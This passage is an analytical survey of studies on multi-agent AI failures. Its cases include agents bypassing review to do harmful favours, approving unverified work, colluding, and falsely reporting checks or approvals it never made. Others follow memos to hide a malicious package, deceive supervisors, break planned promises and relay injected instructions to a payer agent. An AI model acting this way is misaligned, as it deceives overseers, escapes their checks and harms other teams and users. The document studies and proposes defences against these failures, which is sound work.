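An agent can stay within its access permissions, which determine what its tools will let it do, and still bypass the workflow by skipping steps that should come first. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) presents FavorBench, a test built around this gap.

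Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and the software lets each edit only the files it owns. When one agent (the requester) needs a change in a file that belongs to the other (the owner), it should send the change to a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm other teams. But the software doesn't stop the owner from making the change for the requester without review, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour.

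Each run, or trajectory, has twelve tasks. The reviewer is available for the first two and then stops responding. Each agent earns points only for its own tasks, and the owner never needs anything from the requester, so the owner can't expect a favour in return. Five of the ten later tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks a service belonging to a team with no agent present. In every trap, a more careful change would help the requester without harming anyone.

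Favours occurred in 58.8% of the 400 trajectories. Of the favours that owners completed on trap tasks, 43.7% harmed an absent team. This rate varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the harmless version, and at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks caused harm, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate reached 75.2% in one condition.

The reviewer's absence gave owners the opportunity to do favours. In a smaller comparison using GPT-6-Luna, owners did favours on 54% of tasks after the reviewer stopped responding and on none when the reviewer stayed. Requesters also passed more of their tasks with a reviewer (93%) than without one (54%).

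It is less clear that the owners broke a rule they knew. Under the standard prompt, the repository's administrator, who acts as reviewer, makes changes to files "owned by someone else". But an owner's file is its own, and nothing in the prompt forbids editing it for a colleague. The researchers' intended workflow excludes such edits, but an agent would have to infer this. Many of the favours therefore fail the second criterion and are better described as cases where nobody had fully explained the role.

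Choudhury and colleagues' experiments with added rules support this reading. Under the default instructions, GPT-6-Luna agents did favours on 86% of tasks. When the researchers told agents to ask only the administrator for changes to other agents' files, direct requests to owners stopped, but favours continued on 61% of tasks because owners saw the requests to the administrator in the shared channel and volunteered. When the researchers instead told agents not to make any change that their own task didn't need, favours fell to zero and owners still completed all their own tasks. The agents stopped doing favours once this rule was stated, so there is little sign that they were willing to break it.

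Favours also appeared in an adapted version of CooperBench, a test based on real software projects, in 95% of trajectories. Its prompt comes closer to an explicit prohibition, since it requires a maintainer's approval for an outsider's changes to an owned file and lets members of the owning team merge "their OWN changes". An owner that approves the requester's pending change goes against these rules more plainly, but it also had a tool for approving such changes, which it could have taken as permission.

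### Does a helpful motive change the category?

The owner gained no points by helping and had no hostile aim. This kind of breach arguably needs its own category, since "opportunistic" suggests a self-interested agent. Choudhury and colleagues present the helpful agent problem as a safety challenge distinct from malicious behaviour and explicit collusion.

But the five criteria don't require selfishness, because a reward for someone else can explain a breach just as a reward for the agent can. The payer that skipped the review was helping the factory, and most of the sampled rule-breakers in *Unfinished-Bench* cited the user's goal. If violations meant to help someone belonged in another category, few would be left in this one.

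The motive matters for choosing the right remedy. The functional test is what the owner would do if the requester were going to get its change anyway. The runs with a permanent reviewer come close to this condition, because requesters got most of their changes through review, and owners did no favours. Owners who bypassed review therefore seem to have done so to help the requester succeed. The comparison isn't a perfect test, since an available reviewer might also have reminded owners of the procedure.

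The harm to other teams looks like a side effect. Agents couldn't see it during a task because the tests available to them still passed. Choudhury and colleagues gave agents reports after each task that identified which edits had broken another team's service. The share of favours on trap tasks that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, even though favours rose from 77.5% to 87% of tasks. Agents that wanted to damage the other teams would have had no reason to switch to safer edits.

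Owners stopped doing favours when the researchers cut their allowance from 15 turns per task to four. Four turns were still enough for both their own work and a favour, since owners did favours in 87% of tasks when the instructions told them to help. Without that instruction, they put their own work first.

Some favours may belong under collusion instead. If a requester asks an owner to bypass review, and the owner knows the rule and agrees, the two are colluding. An owner that volunteers the favour makes that decision alone, so the same edit to the same file could need a different label depending on the messages before it. In FavorBench, 47.8% of favours followed a direct request and 52.2% were volunteered.

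### A rule that costs points to follow

Owners in FavorBench had no reward for breaking the workflow. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game, designed by Shi and colleagues, in which the reward favours breaking a rule. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, exchanges messages with the other, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is that an agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete log of tool calls.

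The channel can't carry the log because five rounds of 200-character messages hold about 1,000 characters, and logs typically have between 3,000 and 17,000. An agent can therefore comply only by rejecting its partner's work every time. But Shi and colleagues found that pairs started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of trajectories across ten models.

A verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the other agent's work was actually correct. Let *p* be the probability that it was. Without the log, the expected points are:

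- accept: 10 × *p*
- reject: 10 × (1 − *p*)

Luo and colleagues' untrained agents, running on Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of their tasks. Accepting therefore earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3, so following the rule earns 7.4 fewer points per verdict. The agent is also told after 87% of its rejections that its verdict was wrong. This feedback is about the other agent's answer, not the rule, but it is easy to read as a correction.

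The prompt gives the verdict policy priority over reward, since agents should maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Rejecting satisfies that instruction, so the game differs from the coding tasks with contradictory tests, where nothing resolved the conflict.

Each agent receives the points from both verdicts. Each can expect 17.4 points per episode if both accept, 10 if only one accepts, and 2.6 if neither does. Accepting therefore adds 7.4 points whatever the other agent does. Unlike the sellers in the pricing example, an agent here has the same reason to break the rule whether or not its partner does, so both may break it without coordinating.

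A penalty for accepting bad work is an unreliable fix. Suppose accepting earns 1 point if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ if it isn't, while rejecting loses 1 if the work is correct and earns 1 if it isn't. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without the log still pays better whenever

λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The extra penalty λ would have to exceed about 11.4 at *p* = 0.87 and 36 at *p* = 0.95. As agents become more capable, the expected reward for blind approval rises, so a larger penalty is needed to prevent it.

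The trajectories show agents following the rule at first, then persuading themselves to drop it as the disadvantages of following it became clear. None of Luo and colleagues' untrained agents accepted without the log in the first episode. After each episode, agents write a private reflection that stays in their memory. In Shi and colleagues' records, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had just rejected and then wrote such a reflection accepted next time in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other reflections.

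### One joint breach or two separate ones

Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. This measure counts two breaches in the same episode but doesn't show that either depended on the other. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, uses the same label but also ran an experiment that can test it, replacing one agent and observing the other.

Cahyono tested three models on a shorter version of the channel. Fifteen pairs per model played until both agents had accepted each other's work twice. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. In the replacement test, the rewards stopped and one agent lost its memory, which made it a newcomer. The newcomers never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agents still did in 73% of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56%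 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

If the remaining agents had been trading approvals, they should have stopped once they got nothing in return. Most didn't, which suggests that each had relaxed the rule for itself. The partner still had some influence in two models. GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time with their old partners and Gemini agents 100%. Both accepted less often, but did not stop, when paired with a newcomer that insisted on the rule.

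However, a remaining agent may have been honouring a bargain without knowing that its partner had left, because the newcomer kept its predecessor's name, nobody announced the change, and feedback about verdicts stopped along with the rewards. Cahyono announced the replacement in a further test with GPT-6-Luna, and the acceptance rate stayed at 73%. But no GPT-6-Luna pair had made an explicit agreement, so this doesn't show what an agent with one would do.

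Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to insist on the log. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent received feedback about those verdicts after every episode. The untrained agent still accepted unverified work 69.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can evidently learn to ignore this rule even when its partner rarely breaks it.

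Cahyono also replaced agents while the rewards were still on. With GPT-6-Luna, pairs with one experienced agent returned to repeated mutual acceptance within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of two newcomers. This difference does not show that the experienced agent recruited its new partner, because the experienced agent was already accepting and only the newcomer had to change.

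As a rough check, multiplying the two agents' acceptance rates gives the share of episodes in which both would accept if their verdicts were unrelated.

| Model | Experienced agent accepts | Newcomer accepts | Both accept, if unrelated | Both accept, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 75% | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81% | 49% | 40% | 49% |

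The observed figures for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek are close to what two independent agents would produce. Gemini's figures are further off. Its newcomers accepted more often when paired with an experienced agent (49%) than with another newcomer (22%), so the experienced agents may well have influenced their partners.

Nine of the 45 saved histories began with an explicit agreement, five with Gemini and four with DeepSeek. In one, a Gemini agent proposed that both should accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable. These nine pairs colluded under the working definition, at least at the start, but each of the other 36 looks more like two separate opportunistic violations. After the rewards stopped, all the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs kept accepting in every episode, with or without an agreement, so the agreement had no visible effect on whether the behaviour lasted. Cahyono's explanation is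 that the agents had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, "a belief that does not depend on the partner", which fits agents individually relaxing a rule better than it fits collusion.

Two smaller tests with GPT-6-Luna support the same conclusion. In one, an auditor asked agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if an agent honestly answered "no". All 60 answers were honest, although the agents had accepted the partner's work in 50 of the 60 verdicts in the same episodes. In the other test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked the agent to accept it in return for an earlier acceptance. Agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 episodes. If the agents had been protecting a deal, they should have lied to the auditor and accepted faulty work more often.

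An operator who replaces an agent's partner as a test should announce the change, suspend the reward, and let the remaining agent see that its new partner follows the rule. If the breaches then stop, they probably depended on the old partner. If they continue, the operator has to correct the remaining agent too, even if an agreement started the behaviour.

### What stops the unchecked approvals

Cahyono's other changes help to locate the cause. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

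| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never accepted each other's work in the same episode, so the reward started the behaviour. But the behaviour continued after agents knew that the points had stopped, so a current reward can't explain why it lasted. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" without the reward, and then accepted. A DeepSeek agent noted the change, reminded itself to follow the protocol, and accepted anyway. That agent may no longer have known that it was breaking the rule. An agent can start by breaking a rule knowingly and later misunderstand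 what the rule requires, so an investigator should look at the first breach as well as the latest one.

Wiping both agents' memories ended the mutual approvals in every saved history, so their immediate cause was the agents' record of earlier episodes. Deleting only part of the record usually did not stop the approvals. Even a full wipe does not help for long if the incentive remains. With rewards on, fresh DeepSeek pairs began approving each other's unverified work within four episodes in all 15 runs.

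After repairing the channel, Cahyono told agents that complete logs could now be sent and made one agent's work faulty. Agents with a history of unchecked approval accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. They had apparently approved work without evidence because they couldn't get it, since agents set on approving their partner's work would have ignored the log.

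Even when the channel has room for the complete log, agents may not send it. In Luo and colleagues' version with enough room, untrained agents received the complete log only half the time and accepted without it in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% under a looser check that ignores formatting. The operator would do better to have the software deliver the log automatically.

Luo and colleagues kept the game unchanged and trained the agents. During training, an agent always lost a point for accepting without the log and lost nothing for rejecting without it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, it earned a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. The probability *p* therefore no longer affected what an agent should do without the log. After 192 training runs, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% on ten new sequences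 of tasks. The agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before, 86.5% compared with 87.0%.

The trained agents had the same prompts, memory and feedback as the untrained ones. They were told that a rejection was wrong 164 times, compared with 50 for the untrained agents, because they rejected more. After such feedback, untrained agents loosened the rule in 78% of their reflections and trained agents in 32%. When they loosened it, untrained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time and trained agents 9%. The violations therefore depend not only on the reward but also on how readily feedback overrides a rule the model has read, and training can change that. Luo and colleagues tested this in one game, including versions with a reworded rule and different message limits, so it remains open whether the same training would stop a payer from skipping a review.

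The trained agents accepted each other's work without the log in only one of the 100 test episodes. One of them had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", and it later cited their agreement as a reason for its verdict. Training had removed almost all of the individual rule-breaking, and the remaining case looks more like a bargain between the two agents.

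## Misleading representation of evidence

An agent that skips a required check breaks a rule. If it then reports that it did the check, it also misrepresents the evidence. Agents can misrepresent evidence by accident, and only the deliberate cases are deception.

### The definition of deception

Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. To establish deception under this definition, an investigator has to show that the reader came to believe something false, that the agent intentionally caused this belief, and that the agent did not believe it itself.

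According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), the definitions of belief, intention and deception in this line of work refer only to agents' behavior. Its example is a game in which a defender is either strong or weak and an attacker can't tell which. The defender is rarely weak, so its best policy is to always defend, and the attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. The defender therefore defends when weak in order to prevent an attack.

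Under Ward, Toni and colleagues' definition, a weak defender that stands its ground deceives the attacker, who treats it as strong, but a strong defender that behaves the same way does not, because the attacker's belief is then true.

### False statements

In the pump example, the researcher writes that it found the supplier in the company register, although it never checked. The supplier may well be in the register, so the investigator should specify which belief is false, namely that the researcher checked. The reviewer acts on that belief by approving the file. If the researcher's notes still list the register as something to check, the researcher doesn't share the reviewer's belief.

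To establish intent, the operator could rerun the case with a reviewer that will approve the file whatever it contains. If the researcher then leaves the claim out, it probably wrote the claim to get approval. But a sentence takes little effort to write, so an agent may include it even when approval doesn't depend on it. The researcher might also use the same standard sentences in every file, in which case the claim is false but not written to mislead anyone.

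Citing a hallucinated source usually fails a different part of the definition of deception. Suppose the researcher cites a trade report that doesn't exist and later tries to open it. The attempt suggests that the researcher believes the report exists, in which case it misled the reviewer without deceiving it.

Real cases are harder to classify. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that passed on text from a model-written search summary as "Exact retrieved FIFA lines" and cited a web address that the search had not returned. The agent admitted overclaiming when another agent challenged it. This shows that it could recognise the error once challenged, but not that it knew about the error when it wrote the line.

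A summary can misrepresent evidence by stating an uncertain finding as fact. If the researcher writes that the bank account "probably" belongs to the supplier and the orchestrator shortens this to "account confirmed", the reader will think the evidence is stronger than it is. An operator can check whether the orchestrator changes unwelcome findings in the same way. If "probably fraudulent" also becomes "confirmed fraudulent", the orchestrator is just dropping qualifiers. If it drops them only from findings that favor approving an order, the wording seems to depend on the result, which is some evidence of intent. The orchestrator may also reread its summary later and treat the claim as confirmed. It would then repeat the error without intending to deceive, so the investigator should look at the first summary that changed the word.

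### True statements that mislead

Nothing in the definition requires a false sentence. An agent can cause a false belief by choosing which true facts to report.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a new supplier is as likely to be sound as unsound. A sound supplier gets a good reference 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. The researcher collects five references, three good and two bad, and forwards only the good ones. Each good reference multiplies the odds that the supplier is sound by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so three of them raise the odds from 1 to 5.8, or a probability of 85%. Each bad reference multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the reviewer saw all five, the odds would be 0.23, or a probability of 19%.

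The researcher agent forwarded three real references to the reviewer agent, which wrongly believed there were no others. This is deception if the researcher chose those three for the impression they would give. If it forwarded the first three to arrive, the reviewer is just as wrong, but the researcher didn't intend this. To help tell which happened, the operator can repeat the case with the bad references arriving first and see which ones the researcher forwards.

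Leaving out a doubt can also mislead, depending on what the reader takes silence to mean. If the file has a box for concerns and the researcher leaves it blank, the reviewer will conclude that there were none. If nobody expects the researcher to list concerns, the omission leaves the reviewer uninformed but doesn't create a false belief. Similarly, a negotiator that keeps its price limit private doesn't usually deceive anyone, because the other side knows that a limit exists and hasn't been disclosed.

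In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an agent made a statement that was at least partly true but misleading. The agent was coordinating a customer case and filed it as pending because several other agents "did not issue records", naming the marketing agent among them. The marketing agent had issued no record, but a reader would assume that someone had asked it for one, when none of the four messages in the run went to it.

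In another run, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents and the merchant had 40 in stock. The merchant's agent said that its "customer-facing commitment" was two tents and that it couldn't disclose stock figures. That may have been accurate, but it also falsely claimed that the other six would have to wait for a delivery from the factory. The shopper's agent had already noticed that a public warehouse record contradicted this, but it still left without buying.

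### Recording the false picture and the intent separately

An auditor should record separately whether a report misled its reader and whether the agent meant it to. Whatever the agent intended, the operator has to correct the false impression wherever it has spread. For example, if a reviewer approved three orders because the agent reported a register check that it never made, someone has to reopen all three.

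Intent still matters for the repair, because a researcher agent trying to get the approval may evade a new check, for example by sending the register's reply for a different firm with a similar name.

Either finding can also occur without the other. If the researcher reports a check it never made but the reviewer consults the register independently, nobody ends up with a false belief. An auditor who recorded only whether readers were misled would miss this failed attempt at deception. The entry for intent also needs an "unresolved" option, because a trace often shows that a claim was false without showing what its author believed.

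### Reports without their sources

In a multi-agent system, an agent may have only another agent's report of a source, and it may not check further even when it could. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a source again to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted each other's statements about the outside world without checking them. One coordinator praised its colleagues for supplying "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" and filed the answer without opening any of them, so it had no way of knowing that the sources were real.

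Several reports may also rest on one piece of evidence. Suppose a register entry multiplies the odds that a supplier is sound by four, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. If three agents report the entry and the reader treats their reports as separate findings, the odds rise to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or a probability of 98%. The reader's estimate should still be 80%, because only one agent may have checked the register and the others may have read its message.

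In a test where no agent had web access, two agents compared findings and one wrote that "two independent agents, two independent checks" had reached the same conclusion, which was correct. In another run, only one agent had web access. Its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so the agent reported that it had no access, without ever trying the other route it was allowed to use. The other agents had no better information, and the team scored zero.

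Some agents avoided the problem by stating what evidence their reports were based on. One agent, a communications analyst, began its reply by saying that it had only one document, an email, and listed five others that it didn't have. A reader who gets such a note can judge how much to rely on the report, and can pass the note on with it.

### Approvals that nobody gave

In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' contract negotiations, an agent responsible for the terms made a claim much like the pump researcher's invented check. It reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where one should have been. Audits of the negotiations frequently found such false claims, although the paper doesn't give a rate, and its taxonomy is meant to show which failures occur, not how often.

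The method compared each claim an agent made to another agent with the actions in its log and flagged any claim that no action supported. People then checked the flags by hand, because a gap in the log can make a true claim look invented. These checks can show that a claimed approval was missing, but not whether the agent knew. The agent may have planned to file the approval and reported the plan as done, saved the approval in the wrong place, or trusted someone else's word. It may also have knowingly made a false claim because it wanted to close the deal.

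In another scenario, an agent that had built a data release refused to write the sign-off that the release needed from a governance agent. It told the governance agent that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine" and that a sign-off written by the engineer whose work it approves would be worthless as a control. An operator can enforce this by letting only the approver's account create the approval record. The words "Approved and filed" would then not count as approval unless the record existed.

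### Following a cover-up instruction

In some scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave one agent a private memo with instructions not to mention a certain fact and to tell a different story, while another agent held the evidence.

In one security incident, the lead was working under such a memo and isolated one gateway, but an analyst's records showed that the intruder had used another. The analyst pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to isolate the right gateway, but the lead refused. In a software release, a security reviewer asked whether the new version contained a package known to be malicious. The release agent wouldn't say, then shipped the version and mentioned only a harmless update. The reviewer had filed a decision to block the release, but this could not stop it. The two runs still received outcome scores of 0.71 and 0.88 out of 1.

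The aim of hiding the fact started with whoever wrote the memo, but the agent may have adopted it.

The agent may believe the memo's story until it sees contrary evidence. In that case, the memo's author is deceiving the readers through an agent that doesn't know the story is false, much like the person who plants a false note about a cache. This excuse no longer applied to the lead in the security incident once it had read the analyst's evidence, unless it had reason to think the evidence was wrong.

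The agent may still have been trying only to obey, with the false belief as a side effect. That depends on whether obeying required the false belief. An agent told in a memo only to enter a particular address in a form can comply whether or not anyone believes the entry. But if the memo tells it to keep colleagues from finding out, it can comply only by keeping them misinformed. Their false belief is then a means to its goal, and the functional definition treats means as intended.

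To find out whether the release agent meant to deceive its colleagues or was only following the memo, an operator could keep the memo but tell the agent that everyone already knows about the malicious package. If the agent then names the package, it had been leaving it out to maintain its colleagues' false belief. If it still omits the package, it was more likely following the memo's wording. The memo's author is a deceiver in either case, and the agent is one too in the first, so an auditor should make a separate entry for each.

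Better honesty training might make an agent refuse such memos, but the operator would also have to stop people from writing them and enforce the reviewer's block. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a sealed-bid auction withstood dishonest agents because its rules always gave the item to the highest authorised bid, whatever anyone claimed.

### A performer, a supervisor and an auditor

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, tried to measure how often an agent misleads its supervisor over a long project. They had each of 11 models act as a startup consultant, called the performer, and work through 14 tasks, from analysing user research to planning a launch. Later tasks built on earlier answers. Each task had a 50% chance of including a disruptive event, such as missing survey data or investors threatening to withdraw $500,000.

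A supervisor running on GPT-5-mini read each answer and either accepted it or asked for another attempt, up to three per task. It also kept a trust score between −1 and 1. After the run, a separate auditor running on GPT-5 read the complete history and flagged the rounds it considered deceptive. Each model went through 20 runs.

| Model | Rounds flagged as deceptive | Supervisor's mean trust |
|---|---|---|
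| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79% | −0.90 |

The supervisor generally had less trust in models that the auditor flagged in more rounds, but there were exceptions. It trusted o3 more than Claude Sonnet 4, although the auditor flagged o3 about twice as often. It was also satisfied with gpt-oss-120b's work, giving it an average score of 0.31 when 0.2 was enough to pass. Either the supervisor missed a lot of deception or the auditor flagged a lot of honest work.

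The auditor's instructions make the second explanation plausible for some of the flags. The auditor may report deception only where there is "plausible intent to mislead for advantage". But Xu and colleagues count any deviation related to the pressure from the events as strategic, not as hallucination, because the events give the performer a reason to deceive. A motive is weak evidence of intent, since an agent under pressure can also make honest mistakes. The auditor must also answer yes or no for every round and record any doubt in a separate confidence score, so the published rates include rounds that should perhaps count as unresolved.

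Two of the paper's examples show how hard it is to infer intent. Qwen3-235B wrote that 33% of lost customers had left for a particular reason and cited a file that contained no such percentage. The claim is false, but the published exchange doesn't show whether the model knew that. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept citing documents from earlier rounds without giving the round number, despite reminders, then said it had "internalized the requirements". Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it was hiding the truth, but it could equally have believed that it had complied.

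Three experts labelled 155 rounds and agreed with the auditor fairly well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This supports the auditor's reading of the text, but the experts also judged from the text, so their agreement can't show what the performer believed.

An auditor with the full history flagged more rounds than one that saw only the step after each event. The share flagged was 7.1 percentage points higher on average across the four models that Xu and colleagues compared, and 12.6 points higher for GPT-4o. Some of the extra cases were omissions that came several rounds after the event that prompted them.

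Most of the flagged deception was falsification, meaning invented or contradictory facts. Concealment and evasive wording were less common. This may be partly because the auditor could check an invented figure against the files but could detect a concealed fact only if it appeared elsewhere in the history. The performers also had no tools, so the experiment doesn't cover agents that misreport tool results.

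Pressure had a less consistent effect. For DeepSeek V3.1, the flagged share rose steadily from 21% at the lowest level to 48% at the highest. For GPT-4o, it rose from 46% to 65%, then fell to 51% at the highest level, where the model tended to respond with statements about being honest and careful. These figures have wide margins of error. Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor also had more flagged rounds, so some of the differences between models may reflect ability as much as honesty. When Xu and colleagues tested three of the models on a different project, planning a student hackathon, the models ranked in the same order, but all three rates rose by at least 20 percentage points.

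### Planned and unplanned broken promises

An auditor who sees only finished reports has to guess what the agent was planning. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' plans in *When Agents Lie*, where five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, heard the other announcements and then chose its action. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, in single-model and mixed groups, and collected about 126,000 observations.

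An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. The break counts as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the private plan:

premeditation rate = broken commitments where the announcement also differed from the plan / all broken commitments

In one game, diners split a bill and each orders a cheap or expensive meal. An agent that privately plans to order the expensive meal, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one has broken its promise as planned. If an agent plans and announces the cheap meal but changes its mind after hearing the others, it did not plan to break its promise. For games with more than two options, the formula also counts actions that match neither the plan nor the announcement, although Shi and colleagues say in the text that they exclude these.

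GPT-5.2 broke its commitments 96.7% of the time in the diners' game, and over 96% of those breaks were premeditated. In a game where at least one agent has to volunteer or everyone loses, it broke far fewer commitments, and only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated. It usually seems to have changed its plan after the announcements. No model was always honest or always dishonest. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a commitment in a game that rewards a shared minimum effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in the volunteering game.

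A promise that an agent plans to break deceives only if someone believes it. GPT-5.2 agents in the diners' game rated one another's trustworthiness at about 1 out of 5, where 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie. If those ratings reflect what they believed, most of the false announcements fooled nobody and were only attempts at deception. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals and then, as planned, ordered cheap ones. It is hard to see what these false announcements were for, since ordering the cheap meals left everyone better off.

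Mixed groups may contain the clearest victims. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements of cheap meals as promises and so ordered cheaply. If so, the other agents caused it to hold a false belief. But Llama agents also ordered cheaply in all-Llama groups, where they announced expensive meals, so Llama may simply prefer cheap meals. A run in which the GPT-5.2 agents announce expensive meals would help distinguish these explanations.

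The prompts probably raised the premeditation rate. Shi and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own outcome and asked it separately what it would do and what it would say, then showed the agent its own plan before it acted. They describe the measure as self-reported, because a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

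The design is still useful outside games. In the pump example, the researcher could write a private list of completed checks before drafting the file for the reviewer. If the researcher marks the register check as outstanding in the list but as done in the file, it is much less likely that the researcher lost track.

### Agreement that misstates the evidence

A group of agents can also misrepresent evidence when none of them appears to intend it. In some medical systems, several agents act as specialists, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. A doctor who sees them agree may assume each one examined the evidence.

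Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They read 720 records of such discussions and identified ten kinds of failure. They then used an auditing model to check 14,400 cases across six systems for these failures, without interfering in the discussions.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
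| The answer follows an agent's role over the evidence | 28.76% |
| An agent makes a factual or visual observation that nothing supports | 16.63% |
| The answer ignores contradictions in the reasoning | 5.48% |
| A wrong consensus overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |

In one case, an agent picked the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp, and the other agents' discussion built on this mistake. In another, several agents chose the same option for reasons that couldn't all be true, and the system presented their choice as a single agreed answer.

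None of these failures requires an agent to intend to create a false belief. The agent that reported a clamp presumably mistook the label for a clamp, and the agents that repeated the observation had no apparent reason to doubt it. The report that they agree is true, but it misleads the doctor, who takes agreement as a sign of several separate examinations when there may have been only one. Zhu and colleagues didn't test for intent, so an individual agent could still have been deliberately misleading the others.

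Medical experts reviewed 200 of the auditor's positive findings and disagreed with 48, so about a quarter of the positive findings may be wrong. Reliance on an agent's role rose from 35.30% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 68.75% at the third. Cases that reach a third attempt may be the ones where the agents found it hardest to agree, which could explain part of the rise.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that doctors treat a unanimous answer as a hypothesis to check, and that systems show them the dissenting views and remaining doubts. A system could also state how many agents went back to the image after the first reading. In the case of the supposed clamp, the doctor would have learned more from that count than from the number of agents that agreed.

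## Unsafe actions from injected content passed along a delegation chain

The agents that mistook a specimen's label for a clamp spread an error of their own. Agents can also spread text that an outsider wrote, and the result may be an unsafe action as well as a false belief. A failure counts as unintended propagation if it meets four criteria:

- The text that decided the outcome came from a source with no authority to instruct the system.
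- At least one agent relayed it to another.
- The agent that acted treated it as a legitimate instruction or an established fact.
- The action would not have happened without it.

Propagation is "unintended" when the agents don't share the attacker's aim, even though the attacker may have wanted exactly what happened. An agent that follows a planted instruction to pay a firm does intend the payment, in the functional sense. But it pays because it mistakes the instruction for one from its own company, and it would stop if it learned otherwise.

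In the pump example, the operator can check the last criterion by deleting the planted sentence from the supplier's page and rerunning the order. If the orchestrator still files the firm as an existing supplier, the sentence wasn't decisive, and the fault probably lies in how the orchestrator sorts orders.

### How a sentence gains authority

The supplier's claim to have clearance passes through three agents, and each of them knows less about it than the one before.

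| Agent | What it reads | What it can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The claim, on the supplier's own website | Nothing is missing yet |
| Orchestrator | A summary stating that the firm has clearance | That the supplier made this claim about itself |
| Payer | An order to pay for a repeat purchase | That the order depends on any claim about clearance |

The researcher agent reads the injected sentence as data, but its summary presents the sentence as a finding, as credible as the researcher's other findings. The orchestrator turns that finding into an instruction, which the payer agent has good reason to follow. Yang and colleagues describe this loss of origin in published attacks.

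Asking agents to mention their sources is a weak remedy, judging by *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a set of 900 test tasks for agent teams in software and data engineering. In one group of tasks, the researchers gave an agent a unique identifier that the team should have passed on word for word, and measured how far it got. On average, the identifier travelled 94.0% of the way to the last agent with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, 80.3% with GPT 4.1 mini and 62.6% with Llama 3.1 8B.

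The identifiers were most likely to be lost where one agent merged reports from several others. With GPT 4.1 mini, they covered only 50% of the distance in teams with such merging points, compared with 96–100% in teams where agents could reach each other more directly. The merging agent often dropped details that appeared in only one report, and a note such as "according to the supplier" is that kind of detail. The identifiers in the study weren't source labels, but a source label that agents copy themselves could be lost in the same handovers, so the software should attach it and carry it along.

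### The confused deputy

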